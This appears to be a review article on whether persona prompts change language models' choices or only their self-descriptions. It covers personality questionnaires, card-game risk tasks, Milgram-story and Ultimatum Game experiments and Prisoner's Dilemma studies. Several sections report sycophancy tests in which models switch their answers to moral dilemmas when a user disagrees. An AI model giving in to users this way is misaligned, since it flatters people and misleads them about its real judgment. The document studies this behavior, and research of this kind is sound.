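# Do persona prompts change what language models do, or only what they say about themselves?

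## Persona prompts, personality questionnaires and tests of behavior

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and what they write depends heavily on the text that comes before the user's question. A persona prompt is a piece of this earlier text that tells the model to be, or to answer as, a certain character, such as an agreeable person or a truck driver who goes camping at weekends. It is usually in the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before the conversation and that the model receives with every message. Companies use persona prompts to give a chatbot a particular tone and style, and researchers use them to simulate people in surveys and experiments.

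Both uses assume that a model told to be cautious will go on to act cautiously. Checking this takes both a self-report, which is the model's answers to questions about its own traits, attitudes or intentions, and a behavioral task, which researchers score on what the model chooses or does in a situation. Persona prompts change self-reports a great deal, but their effect on behavior is much less settled. In some experiments the model's choices hardly change, a mismatch that *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) made well known. In others they change a lot, sometimes in the direction opposite to what the persona implies. Some researchers conclude that personas change little besides self-description, while others find real changes in choices or think the effect depends on the wording and the situation.

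### From one adjective to a biography

The shortest personas are a single line. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) gives the example "You are a moderately risk-tolerant person" and describes the format as common. Longer personas describe a trait in a few sentences. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), models played customers making reservations. Each received a description of one trait and an instruction to express it through behavior and never name it. The longest personas are biographies, which may not mention personality at all, leaving the model to infer it. One biography used in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) describes a mother who lives by a lake and owns a custom upholstery shop.

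These forms have different effects. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* compared several wordings meant to produce the same range of attitudes to risk, and fitted a parameter, θ, to the agents' choices. With every wording, θ rose as the persona's level rose. But personas written as general personality statements produced a narrower range of θ (0.07 to 0.92) than a wording aimed at risk itself (0.00 to 1.35), and they also unintentionally changed how the agents learned.

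Much of the later research borrows a graded method from Serapio-García and colleagues. It builds on the Big Five, the standard set of personality traits in psychology: openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to anxiety and low mood). The researchers took a published list of adjectives that mark the low and high ends of each trait, such as "silent" and "talkative" for extraversion, and extended it to 104. They then put qualifiers in front of the adjectives to make a ladder of nine levels:

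- Levels 1 to 4 use the low adjectives: "extremely silent", "very silent", "silent", "a bit silent".
- Level 5 is "neither silent nor talkative".
- Levels 6 to 9 climb the high side in reverse order, from "a bit talkative" to "extremely talkative".

Each prompt combines a short biography with several adjectives at the same level. At level 4 of extraversion, the persona reads, in part, "I'm a bit introverted, a bit unenergetic, a bit silent". Five traits at nine levels make 45 profiles, and pairing each with 50 biographies gives 2,250 prompts per model. Using many biographies produces a range of scores at each level, since a single score might be a fluke of wording.

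The ladder allows a finer test than comparing "agreeable" with "disagreeable". If a prompt controls a trait, each step up should produce a bit more of it.

### How a model takes a personality test

A Big Five questionnaire is a list of short statements, called items, each rated on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree, or very inaccurate) to 5. The Big Five Inventory has 44 items, such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative". The IPIP-NEO, which Serapio-García and colleagues used as their main measure, has 300 items, 60 for each trait.

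They gave the model each item in a separate prompt containing the persona, the statement and the scale, in that order. Where they had access to the model's internal probabilities, they took the most likely continuation among "1", "2" and so on as the answer. With other models, they restricted the output to the five options. Separate prompts prevent one answer from influencing the next, which differs slightly from giving the questionnaire to a person, who remembers earlier answers.

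A trait's score is the average of the answers to its items. Some items are reverse-keyed, which means that agreement counts against the trait, so their answers are first subtracted from 6. For example, if a model answers 4 to "is talkative", 5 to "is the life of the party" and 2 to "is quiet around strangers" on a three-item extraversion scale, the last answer becomes 6 − 2 = 4, and the score is (4 + 5 + 4) / 3 = 4.33. Reverse-keying half the items also means that a model that answers 5 to everything gets a middling 3 instead of a high score.

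Before trusting such a score, psychologists check that the items hang together. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha,

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score),

where k is the number of items. If the items rise and fall together, the total varies much more than the separate items do and α approaches 1. If they share no pattern, α is near zero or even negative. PaLM 62B, a Google model without training to follow instructions, had values between −0.55 and 0.67 across the five traits. The version of the same size with that training had 0.84 to 0.96. For this reason most work on the subject uses instruction-tuned models, those that developers have trained further to follow instructions and behave as an assistant.

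The ladder works very well on such models. In eleven of the twelve that Serapio-García and colleagues tested, the prompted level and the questionnaire score had an average rank correlation of at least 0.80 (1 would mean that they always rise together). The median extraversion score of the largest model, Flan-PaLM 540B, rose from 1.07 at the lowest level to 4.98 at the highest, nearly the whole scale. The score of the small Mistral 7B Instruct rose only from 2.32 to 3.10. Setting all five traits at once was harder for every model, though the best still shifted each trait by at least 2.5 points on average.

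It is less clear how significant it is when a model's questionnaire answers match its persona prompt. A model that has been told it is extremely talkative needs little beyond reading comprehension to agree with the statement "I am the life of the party."

### What counts as behavior

Personality psychologists distinguish between what people report about themselves, what others report about them, and what they do. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same division to models. Papers on personas use "behavior" for several things, some of which hardly fit the third category.

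The loosest use of the word "behavior" is for writing style. Serapio-García and colleagues had models write social media posts under the 2,250 prompts, then used software to estimate personality from the text, as an outside observer might. Questionnaire scores and text scores correlated at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in people. The preprint treats this as an influence on behavior, whereas the abstract of the peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, refers more modestly to "the style in which LLMs respond". The modest phrase seems right, because a prompt for extreme neuroticism changed the posts' vocabulary, and they used many words like "depressed" and "stressed".

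Tests that use imagined scenarios come closer to measuring behavior than questionnaires do. The model reads about a situation and rates or picks what it would do. TRAIT, which Zhao and colleagues discuss, is a test of this type, made by rewriting questionnaire items as everyday scenarios. The scenarios are more concrete than questionnaire items, but the model is still only saying what it would do, and its answer has no consequences.

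When a model plays a game, its answer is also its move. *Assessing Social Alignment* (Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues, 2024) uses the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split an imaginary $10 and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, leaving both with nothing if it is rejected. The model played the responder 50 times for every combination of offer and trait level, so its acceptance rates can be compared with human data.

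The same team also had models narrate a character's choice. The researchers retold Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment as a story in which "The Teacher" has orders to give "The Learner" increasingly strong electric shocks. They gave the persona to the Teacher, the model continued the story, and a model acting as judge decided whether the Teacher had stopped. This measures how the model portrays such a character. That may be what a novelist or a social scientist wants, but it may differ from what the model does when it is assigned the persona and makes the choice itself.

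Tests in which a model acts with tools are the least like questionnaires. In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 86 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip, along with web search, a code runner and a way to question a simulated user. A judge model then labeled each run on 23 aspects of behavior, including whether the agent asked for missing information, when it searched and what it did when the user's requirements conflicted. The agent's choices have consequences within the task. For example, an agent that never asks questions may plan a trip around a car the user doesn't have.

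In tool use, too, prompting can have uneven effects even when the prompt names the behavior. Song and colleagues instructed Gemma 4 12B, a small Google model, to adopt its rarest behavior on each point. Heavy use of decorative symbols rose from 3% of runs to 97%, but the target behavior for handling missing information stayed at 1.6%. A persona prompt only implies how the model should behave, so it is unlikely to work where an explicit instruction fails.

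### Four questions that are easy to run together

When a paper reports that personas do or do not "affect behavior", it may be answering any of these:

- Does behavior move at all when the persona changes?
- Does it move in the direction that the prompt requests?
- Does it match the behavior of people who have that trait?
- Does the model's self-report predict its behavior?

An invented example shows how the answers can differ. Four models play a card game in which they can flip up to 32 cards, and each flip risks a loss. Each model plays once without a persona and once as an "extremely cautious" person, and both times it fills in a questionnaire that scores caution from 1 to 5.

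| Model | Caution score, no persona | Cards flipped, no persona | Caution score, cautious persona | Cards flipped, cautious persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.2 | 22 | 4.9 | 8 |
| B | 3.0 | 20 | 4.7 | 4 |
| C | 3.4 | 20 | 4.5 | 4 |
| D | 3.2 | 18 | 4.3 | 8 |
| Average | 3.2 | 20 | 4.6 | 6 |

The models' behavior changes in the requested direction, from an average of 20 cards flipped to 6, since a cautious player should flip fewer. Now suppose that people who score 4.6 on this questionnaire flip three fewer cards than people who score 3.2. The models flip 14 fewer, so the size of their change doesn't match the difference between people. Anyone using them to simulate cautious people would exaggerate the effect of caution almost fivefold.

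How well self-report predicts behavior depends on whether one compares models under the same prompt or pools results across prompts. Among the four models with the persona, the correlation between caution score and cards flipped is exactly zero. A reports the most caution and D the least, and both flip eight cards. The correlation is also zero without the persona. Pooling all eight games gives a correlation of −0.94, because the persona prompt raised the caution scores and reduced the number of cards flipped. Only the zero correlations are useful to someone who wants to know which model will play safest. The 0.67 for social media posts is also a pooled correlation, computed across prompts that set both the questionnaire scores and the posts.

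The answers also differ in real data. In the Milgram story, GPT-4o's Teacher went up to shock level 29 on average with no persona, to level 34 as the least agreeable character, and only to between 5 and 6 as the most agreeable. Most readers would say this large change was in the requested direction. But in the human study that Zakazov and colleagues use for comparison, more agreeable people gave stronger shocks, perhaps because they also find it hard to defy an experimenter.

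Without a persona, models' self-reports predict their behavior rather poorly. Song and colleagues asked 14 models to pick their own typical behavior on each of the 23 points. The models' choices matched their most common observed behavior in 51% of cases, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Zhao and colleagues derived behavioral traits from thousands of recorded agent runs and compared them with Big Five scores. Extraversion had a correlation of 0.07 with the nearest trait, an energetic way of narrating the work. Neither result is evidence about whether a persona prompt can change behavior.

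### How well traits predict acts in people

These numbers are less damning when compared with those for people, which are also low. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which a person's broad traits rarely correlate with a specific act above about 0.20; Zhao and colleagues put the figure nearer 0.30. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation it accounts for, so 0.20 means 4% and 0.30 means 9%. A person's intention to perform the particular act correlates with it much more strongly, at about 0.47, or 22%.

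The gap between trait questions and intention questions comes mostly from how specific they are. Kocielnik and colleagues contrast the trait item "I see myself as someone who is cautious" with an intention to flip cards carefully when making risky decisions in a particular card game. The trait item averages over all of a person's life, including driving, money and relationships, and the card game is a small part of that. Situations also differ in how much room they leave for personality. For example, both bold and timid drivers stop at a red light. The intention questions come from the Theory of Planned Behavior, which predicts a specific action from a person's attitudes, perceived norms, perceived control and intention toward it. The same team tried this theory on language models.

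People also show a weak link between broad traits and single acts, so finding one in language models doesn't show that they are unusual. But the comparison needs some care, because the human figures describe ordinary differences among people, while prompts ranging from "extremely low" to "extremely high" cover a far wider range, which tends to raise correlations. If personas affect behavior at all, a correlation pooled across such prompts should easily exceed 0.20.

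Comparisons of models without personas have the opposite problem, because a link as strong as the one found in people is hard to detect in a small sample. The largest correlation that Zhao and colleagues found between a behavioral trait and its Big Five counterpart was 0.20 in size, and in the wrong direction. With the number of models they had, a correlation of that size in either direction would not be statistically distinguishable from zero.

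## The case that personas change only self-description

On the most skeptical view of personas, models match the words of the persona prompt to the words of a questionnaire item and rarely do more. This matching takes little beyond reading comprehension. A card game or a moral dilemma has no such words to match, so to act on an agreeable persona, the model has to work out what an agreeable character would do in that situation, and then do it even where its training makes something else more likely.

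If that is right, a developer who checks a "cautious" assistant with a questionnaire learns only that its self-description matches its instructions. The main evidence comes from *The Personality Illusion*, though doubts about models' self-descriptions are older.

### An early test without personas

*Is Self-knowledge and Action Consistent or Not* (Ai, He and colleagues, 2024) tested whether chatbots' descriptions of themselves matched their choices. It used 180 statements from three personality questionnaires, two built on the Big Five and one on the Myers-Briggs types. Sixteen volunteers, one of each Myers-Briggs type, supplied situations from their own lives to go with the statements, each with two opposite courses of action. For "You are the life of the party", the situation is a birthday party or a casual get-together, where one can either blend in with low-key conversation or start games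 and entertain people. The model rated each statement from 1 to 7. Separately, it rated each situation from 1 (action A applies completely) to 7 (action B does). A pair counted as consistent if the two ratings differed by at most one point.

Five of the twelve models gave nothing usable, such as the same number for every item, and two more contradicted themselves too often. That left GPT-4, GPT-3.5, ChatGLM3 and two sizes of Vicuna. On average, 57% of their pairs were consistent, compared with 85% for 16 people who answered the same questions. GPT-4 reached 79%, above the least consistent person (74%), while the other four models got between 47% and 53%. Those four did only somewhat better than picking both numbers at random, which would give a consistent pair 39% of the time (19 of the 49 possible combinations).

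The experiment didn't assign the models personas, so it can't show what personas do. The "action" it measures is also just another rating, this time of an imagined scenario. For the statement "You shirk your duties", the scenario is that someone points out a mistake in your work, and the options are to take responsibility or to shirk it, which nearly repeats the questionnaire item. The low figures are a good reason to distrust the self-descriptions of the weaker chatbots of the time, but they are weak evidence about behavior.

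### From ratings to tasks

Han and colleagues replaced the second set of ratings with tasks. They tested 18 models: six open base models, which have learned only to continue text, the instruction-tuned version of each, and larger instruction-tuned models. Each model took the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation, the ability to manage one's thoughts, emotions and actions in pursuit of a goal. To avoid relying on one wording, the researchers used three neutral system prompts: an empty one, "You are a helpful assistant" and "Respond to instructions". They also varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is.

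Instruction tuning made the models' self-reports look more like a personality. The tuned models described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic than the base models. Their scores varied less on five of the six traits, and the traits were related to self-regulation much as they are in people. Han and colleagues call this the personality illusion, a coherent self-description that does not predict or control what the model does.

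They tested the second half of that claim with four tasks.

The risk task is a version of the Columbia Card Task from research on people. The prompt describes 32 face-down cards and gives the number of good and bad cards, the points a good card adds, and the points a bad card subtracts. Turning over a bad card ends the game. The prompt instructs the model to maximize its total points and to state how many cards it will turn over. The model gives one number from 0 to 32 in advance and never turns over a card.

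The stereotyping test adapts the human Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair words with social groups. The model receives a list of words such as "peace", "violence", "love" and "anger", and writes "Black" or "White" after each. The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no preference.

**Honesty about its own knowledge.** The model answers a question in one word and rates its confidence from 0 to 10. It then sees the question and its answer again and gives a second confidence rating. Calibration measures how closely the model's confidence matches the share of questions it gets right. For example, a model with an average confidence of 90% that gets 65% right is overconfident by 25 points. Consistency measures how closely the two confidence ratings match.

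In the sycophancy test, the model answers yes or no to a moral dilemma. It then gets the same dilemma with an added line in which the user prefers the opposite answer and calls it more ethical. The score is the percentage of dilemmas on which the model switches its answer. The idea goes back to Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people gave plainly wrong answers because everyone else in the room had.

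For most combinations of trait and task, research on people predicts whether the trait will increase or decrease the behavior the task measures. For example, self-regulated people take fewer risks, and agreeable people are more inclined to flatter others and go along with them.

### Self-reports that rarely predicted behavior

Across the six traits, about 24% of the links between a self-reported trait and a task score were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction found in people, about the rate expected by chance. The share was highest for agreeableness, at 75%, and lowest for neuroticism, at 30%. Only Qwen-235B, a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba, clearly differed from chance.

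The 24% is a little puzzling, because if self-reports and behavior were unrelated, only 5% of the links should pass the usual significance threshold, or 10% at the looser threshold that Han and colleagues also mark. Either the two are connected within some models, though not in the way they are in people, or repeated runs of one model are less independent than the statistics assume.

These links may also look weaker than they are, because a model's self-reported agreeableness barely changes across many runs with neutral prompts, and a trait that barely changes can't predict much. Studies of people avoid this problem by comparing individuals who differ. A persona prompt avoids it by deliberately changing the self-report a lot. If behavior still doesn't change, the case for an illusion is much stronger.

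### Two personas, three wordings

For the persona experiment, Han and colleagues chose two pairings of a trait with a task where the expected link had been weak or absent. An agreeable persona should give in to the user more often in the moral dilemmas, and a self-regulated persona should turn over fewer cards.

The study used three persona wordings from earlier research. The first is a plain statement, "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate." The second is an instruction to respond in a way that fits a first-person description. The third is an instruction to adopt an identity and answer in strict accordance with it. Each wording came with three sets of adjectives. For self-regulation, these were combinations of "disciplined", "persistent", "goal-oriented", "organized" and "focused".

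The analysis runs in the opposite direction from the one a reader might expect. It doesn't estimate how much the persona changes the behavior. It asks how well one could guess, from a run's scores, whether the run had the persona or a neutral prompt. The tool is a logistic regression,

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + βx + controls,

where p is the probability that the run had the persona, x is the score in standard deviations, and the controls are the model, the temperature and the variant of the prompt. For the questionnaires, all six traits enter the equation together. For behavior, the only score is the one from the task. Raising e to the power β gives an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of a persona grow when the score rises by one standard deviation.

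| Persona | Score used to guess | β across the three wordings | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | Self-reported agreeableness | 3.6 to 4.4 | 37 to 81 |
| Agreeable | Sycophancy | −0.05 to 0.32 | 0.95 to 1.38 |
| Self-regulated | Self-reported self-regulation | 2.2 to 2.9 | 9 to 18 |
| Self-regulated | Risk-taking | −0.14 to 0.20 | 0.87 to 1.22 |

A β of 3.95, near the middle of the range for agreeableness, means an odds ratio of about 52. One more standard deviation of self-reported agreeableness therefore raises the probability that the run had the persona from 50% to 98%. For risk-taking, measured by how many cards the model chose, the middle of the range is 0.03. That is an odds ratio of 1.03, which raises the probability only from 50% to 51%.

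None of the three coefficients for risk-taking was statistically significant. For sycophancy, the results ranged from no detectable link to a highly significant one (p < 0.001). The largest coefficient, 0.32, was in the expected direction, with models giving in somewhat more when they had the agreeable persona. Han and colleagues fairly call this evidence weak and inconsistent, but it doesn't show that personas have no effect.

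Even in self-reports, where personas work best, the prompts also shifted traits they didn't target. The self-regulation persona had larger coefficients for conscientiousness (4.2 to 4.8) than for self-regulation itself, which is unsurprising because "disciplined" and "organized" are close to a textbook description of conscientiousness. It also had negative coefficients for agreeableness (−1.1 to −1.8) and openness (−2.2 to −2.8). Han and colleagues read these as reductions in the two traits, but each coefficient describes one trait with the other five held constant, so a negative value doesn't necessarily mean that the raw score fell.

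The version of the paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning has the same 18 models and abstract, which describes the effect of personas on behavior as "little or inconsistent". In a new, slightly milder summary for lay readers, Han and colleagues write that persona prompts have a "much weaker effect" on what a model does than on what it says about itself.

### Why a persona might stop at self-description

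Whatever makes a person cautious leads them both to say "I am cautious" and to turn over few cards. Han and colleagues argue that a model's self-reports and behavior have no such common cause. They argue that its self-reports come from patterns in text about people, not from underlying goals or motives, while its behavior in a task depends on the structure and context of that task's prompt. Instruction tuning rewards answers that read well, which makes self-descriptions consistent, but it doesn't reward a model for behaving as it describes itself. The researchers suggest directly rewarding consistent behavior in psychological tasks, or changing the model's internal activations.

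Some later work fits this account. In *ActTraitBench* (2026), 12 of 14 models followed assigned personas more closely in self-reports than in decisions. In *Personality Without Persons?* (2026), Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues go further and deny that Big Five scores measure an equivalent of human personality in language models.

But the regressions are far from establishing the explanation. They show that two task scores poorly predict whether a model had a persona. A model without motives would produce that result, but so would a model that takes the persona seriously and concludes that it makes no difference to the task.

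The card game shows how a persona could change a model's self-description without changing its choices. Suppose that 31 cards are worth 10 points each and the remaining one loses 250. A player who plans to turn over n cards will score (65n − 5n²)/32 points on average, which is highest at six or seven cards. The model's instructions are to maximize its points. A disciplined, goal-oriented character would presumably try to find the best number, and so would a helpful assistant with no persona. The prediction that the persona should lower the number is based on people, in whom poor self-regulation shows up as impulsiveness, but a model that has to reply with a single number has little opportunity to be impulsive.

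The agreeable persona has a similar problem. Its adjectives include "compassionate", and a compassionate character might well refuse to drop an answer that protects someone in the dilemma. Agreeableness can mean kindness or giving in, and here the two can conflict. The experiment therefore tests at once whether models act on personas and whether these personas imply the predicted act.

The experiment also tested only two pairings of persona and task. It did not test whether a persona changes a model's stereotyping or overconfidence, and moral dilemmas and one card game are too few tasks to support a general claim about behavior. In a follow-up by much of the same team, Kocielnik and colleagues add that the earlier work relied on broad traits and put the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations.

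### How small the effects are

Odds ratios grow exponentially with β, so the comparison of 52 with 1.03 looks more dramatic than it would in the units that psychologists normally use. A rough conversion is possible if one assumes equal numbers of runs with and without the persona, and bell-shaped scores with the same spread in both groups. Let d be the difference between the two group averages, measured in standard deviations within a group. Then

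β = d × √(1 + d²/4),

and the correlation between having the persona and the score is d / √(d² + 4). This ignores the controls and, for the self-reports, the other five traits.

A β of 3.95 then corresponds to a difference of about 2.5 standard deviations and a correlation of 0.78. The largest sycophancy coefficient, 0.32, corresponds to about 0.32 standard deviations and a correlation of 0.16. The middle value for risk-taking gives a correlation of about 0.015.

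Even the best result for behavior, an effect of 0.16, is small next to the 0.78 for self-reports. It is close to the 0.20 typical of the link between broad traits and single acts in people, but this supports the case for personas less than it may seem, because persona prompts move self-reports much further than ordinary people differ from one another.

Showing that the effect is zero is harder, because a non-significant coefficient means only that zero is a plausible value, and other values may be plausible too. To show that a persona makes no practical difference, researchers would have to choose in advance the smallest effect that matters, say five percentage points more switching, and show that the data rule out anything larger. The regressions in *The Personality Illusion* test only whether each coefficient differs from zero.

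They also estimate a single coefficient for all the models together. Including the model as a control adjusts for some models being more sycophantic than others to begin with, but it doesn't allow the persona's effect to vary between models. If an agreeable persona made half of the models switch more often and the other half less often by the same amount, the shared coefficient would be close to zero, even though every model had changed its behavior.

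Something like this did occur in the runs without personas. Over all models, self-reported agreeableness had no significant link with sycophancy (a coefficient of 0.9). But the link was significant and negative among the small models (−10.5), and significant and positive among the large ones (6.6), as it is in people. These numbers concern natural variation in self-reports, not assigned personas, but they make it risky to treat a pooled coefficient near zero as evidence of no effect. The difference between no effect and opposite effects that cancel out may not matter much to a developer who wants one persona prompt that works on any model. It matters a great deal for the claim that personas change only self-description, because that claim requires the effect on behavior to be small in each model.

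### Noise in the measures

A task that measures behavior badly will also make personas look weak. The sycophancy task may have this problem because it counts every switch as giving in to the user. If a model answers yes to a dilemma 80% of the time, and its second answer doesn't depend on its first, it will switch in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of attempts even without any pressure. Separating these random switches from sycophancy would require presenting the dilemma a second time without the user's opinion, which the task doesn't do.

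In the blog post *Can Reasoning Models Think Their Way Out of Sycophancy?*, haliseker ran the same kind of test on 52 dilemmas, and the results suggest that the problem is real. The switches were concentrated in dilemmas that the models had already answered inconsistently before any user disagreed. On the dilemmas with few switches, the initial answer was the same 99.5% of the time. Some of the switching may be sensible deference when a question is hard, and some is probably chance.

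Questionnaires have a different weakness. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) compared how 56 instruction-tuned models answered the ordinary items of the IPIP-NEO, such as "I worry about things", and its reverse-keyed items, such as "I keep my cool". Across 20,993 people, the average answers to the two kinds of item correlated negatively, as they should, between −0.69 and −0.82 depending on the trait. Across models the correlation was positive, between 0.61 and 0.81, so models that gave higher numbers to one kind of item also tended to give higher numbers to its opposite.

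Meyer and colleagues call this response bias, a tendency to answer toward one end of the scale whatever the item is about. If ρ is the correlation between the two kinds of items, the bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the consistent differences between respondents. In models, ρ was 0.68 for neuroticism, so the bias accounted for 84% of those differences. Across the five traits, it accounted for 81% to 90% in models and 9% to 16% in people. The bias was smaller in the proprietary models but still present.

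This supports the skeptics' distrust of questionnaires, at least for comparing one model with another. But it doesn't explain well why personas change self-reports. Meyer and colleagues tested every model in its default state, without personas. And if a persona merely made a model give higher numbers to everything, reverse-keyed items would largely cancel out the effect. A model has to understand the items to produce shifts as large as those in the persona experiment.

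They also found the same bias in behavioral tests of risk preference, such as choices between lotteries. When the risky option was labeled "A" about as often as "B", the models' choices lost all internal consistency, and on one task Cronbach's alpha fell to −0.52. A similar bias can distort scores on the tasks in *The Personality Illusion*. A model that answers "yes" to every dilemma, whatever it reads, never changes its answer and so gets a perfect score for independence. If neither the questionnaire nor the task measures a stable disposition, the lack of a link between them is weak evidence that models describe themselves one way and act another.

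### Models that reason before answering

Han and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and by late 2026 this is a considerable limitation. In the same blog post, haliseker addressed a small part of it by giving the Big Five Inventory and the moral dilemmas, without personas, to two small reasoning models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama. In both, the correlation between self-reported agreeableness and switching was about −0.02. The Llama model had the higher self-reported agreeableness score (3.55 against 3.31 out of 5) but switched on only 12% of the dilemmas, compared with 31% for the Qwen model.

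Long reasoning did not make the two measures agree here, but the test was not very sensitive. Each model ran under 27 combinations of neutral prompt, temperature and random seed, and 27 data points are usually too few to detect a true correlation of 0.20.

The written reasoning is perhaps more informative than the correlations. In 73% of the switches, the model built a new ethical argument for the opposite answer, such as moving from saving the most lives to respecting each person's right to life. It openly deferred to the user in only 15%. A model can build a new argument like this without consulting any idea of itself as agreeable. On the skeptical view, models answer without first working out what their persona would do. A reasoning model with a persona in its system prompt could at least write out what a cautious or agreeable character would do before answering, but neither *The Personality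 Illusion* nor the blog post tested whether it does.

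## The case that personas change choices

In several experiments, models made very different choices when playing a kind character than when playing a cruel one, although only the persona had changed. If personas changed only self-description, the choices would have been much the same. The main example comes from Zakazov and colleagues, who adapted the Milgram story and the Ultimatum Game from *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2022). They varied the simulated participants' personalities instead of their names, which were the only difference between participants in the earlier work.

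### How far the Teacher goes

The introduction to the Milgram story lists the Teacher's personality traits. Each stage then gives the voltage and whether the Learner answered correctly, and the model writes what the Teacher does next. If the Teacher hesitates, the Experimenter demands obedience, and the run ends if more than five demands fail at one stage. Otherwise it continues until the Teacher stops or reaches the maximum voltage. At 315 volts, the Learner pounds on the walls and no longer responds.

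To save money, the team tested only the lowest and highest settings of agreeableness and conscientiousness, with 50 runs per persona. The table gives the average level at which runs ended. These levels seem to be stages of the story, since Milgram's machine had only 30 switches.

| Model | No persona | Least agreeable | Most agreeable | Least conscientious | Most conscientious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
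| GPT-4o | 29.4 | 33.9 | 5.5 | 28.5 | 29.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 33.4 | 35.4 | 24.7 | 33.3 | 33.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.6 | 27.1 | 15.4 | 19.1 | 25.3 |

With the most agreeable persona, all of GPT-4o's Teachers quit before 315 volts. Their average is about 3.9 standard deviations below the average without a persona. The same difference is about 0.9 for DeepSeek V3 and 0.7 for Llama 3.3. Even the smallest of these is about twice the largest effect on sycophancy in *The Personality Illusion* (about 0.32). The comparison is rough, because the standard deviations here measure variation between runs of a single model.

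The result held when the introduction was reworded. Over 20 runs per persona, GPT-4o's averages were 26.8 without a persona, 35.3 for the least agreeable Teacher and 7.1 for the most agreeable. But the August 2024 version of GPT-4o reacted much more strongly to the most agreeable persona than the May 2024 version did. Zakazov and colleagues take this as a sign that post-training affects how a model responds to personas.

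They interpret agreeableness as a proxy for how "good" or "evil" the Teacher is. The most agreeable Teachers often worry about the Learner, show remorse and apologize for the shocks. As in Han and colleagues' moral dilemmas, an agreeable character could either be kind or give in. The models mostly made the Teacher kind, whereas the agreeable people in the human study tended to give in.

Conscientiousness had no significant effect on the stopping level compared with runs without a persona, whereas more conscientious people gave stronger shocks. The null result is convincing for GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, whose averages are very close, but less so for Llama. Llama's averages at the two extremes of conscientiousness are 6.3 levels apart, and with 50 runs each, a direct comparison would be significant at the usual threshold.

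The persona may also have changed how often Teachers refused an order and then carried on, which the stopping level doesn't measure. Zakazov and colleagues counted these refusals. GPT-4o's least conscientious Teachers refused 0.49 times per level and its most conscientious ones 0.29 times. The rate also fell in DeepSeek V3 (from 0.30 to 0.20) and in Llama (from 0.73 to 0.31). The most conscientious Teachers seem to have refused less often before reaching the same stopping level, which is a little closer to the human pattern.

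### More open and less accepting

The Ultimatum Game allowed a finer test. Seven models played the responder at all nine levels of agreeableness and openness. To separate the effect of the persona from that of the money, the researchers fitted

acceptance = θ(level) + b × offer + c,

where θ has a separate value for each of the nine levels. The equation therefore doesn't assume that each step up the ladder has the same effect, or even the same direction.

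The models accepted more offers as the persona's agreeableness rose, but all seven accepted fewer as its openness rose. The openness result also held across five wordings of the persona in GPT-4o-mini. In the human study that Zakazov and colleagues use for comparison, people high in either trait were more willing to accept unfair offers.

The changes were also uneven, and only GPT-4's acceptance moved in one direction as the trait level increased. GPT-4o-mini's acceptance, for instance, tended to rise with agreeableness, but the trend broke between levels 5 and 7. Raising agreeableness slightly could therefore make a negotiator slightly tougher instead of more accommodating.

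The same models had answered a 300-item questionnaire consistently with their personas, but their answers did not indicate that the "open" ones would reject more offers. Of the study's four pairs of trait and task, only agreeableness in the Ultimatum Game shifted choices in the same direction as it does in people. Two pairs shifted them in the opposite direction, and conscientiousness in the Milgram story had no reliable effect. The study therefore supports the view that personas change choices, but it gives little reason to expect those choices to match those of a real person with the same personality.

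### Games played with scores, types and biographies

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the most common test in later work. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

*Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in Large Language Model agents* (Sakai, Yokoyama et al., 2026) used a minimal persona, a list of Big Five scores with no adjectives. Three OpenAI models played ten games of ten rounds against each of five scripted opponents, such as one that always cooperates and one that copies the other player's last move. When the researchers set agreeableness to 1 and left the other scores unchanged, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated, even with the opponent that always did. Setting it to 5 made both models cooperate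 more, including with opponents who exploited them, though GPT-5 was more careful with those opponents. Changing the other four traits had little effect, except that low extraversion slightly reduced cooperation in GPT-3.5.

In another condition, the prompt contained the model's own scores on the Big Five Inventory. Cooperation stayed the same or rose. GPT-5 had often defected in the last round, when the opponent could no longer retaliate, but with its own scores in the prompt it almost always cooperated with cooperative opponents. The scores seem to act as new text that the model takes into account, because repeating them should change nothing if the questionnaire already measures whatever drives the model's choices. This supports the skeptics' distrust of the questionnaire, but it also suggests that they are wrong to conclude that a persona prompt can't change what the model does.

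Personality types produce a similar split. Qiu (2025), in *NetworkGames*, gave a small Llama model the 16 Myers-Briggs types and had every type play 20-round games against every type, ten times per pairing. "Feeling" types, whom the system describes as guided by personal values and harmony, cooperated in 76% of rounds, and "Thinking" types in 22%. Introverts and extraverts differed by less than six percentage points. The agents could see their opponent's type, which also affected play, but each type met the same set of opponents. The gap between Thinking and Feeling types remained significant in Qwen and Gemma models, and official descriptions of the types gave much the same results as Qiu's own. The size of the gap is less trustworthy, because Qiu chose the Llama model after finding that some models exaggerate the stereotypes and others flatten them.

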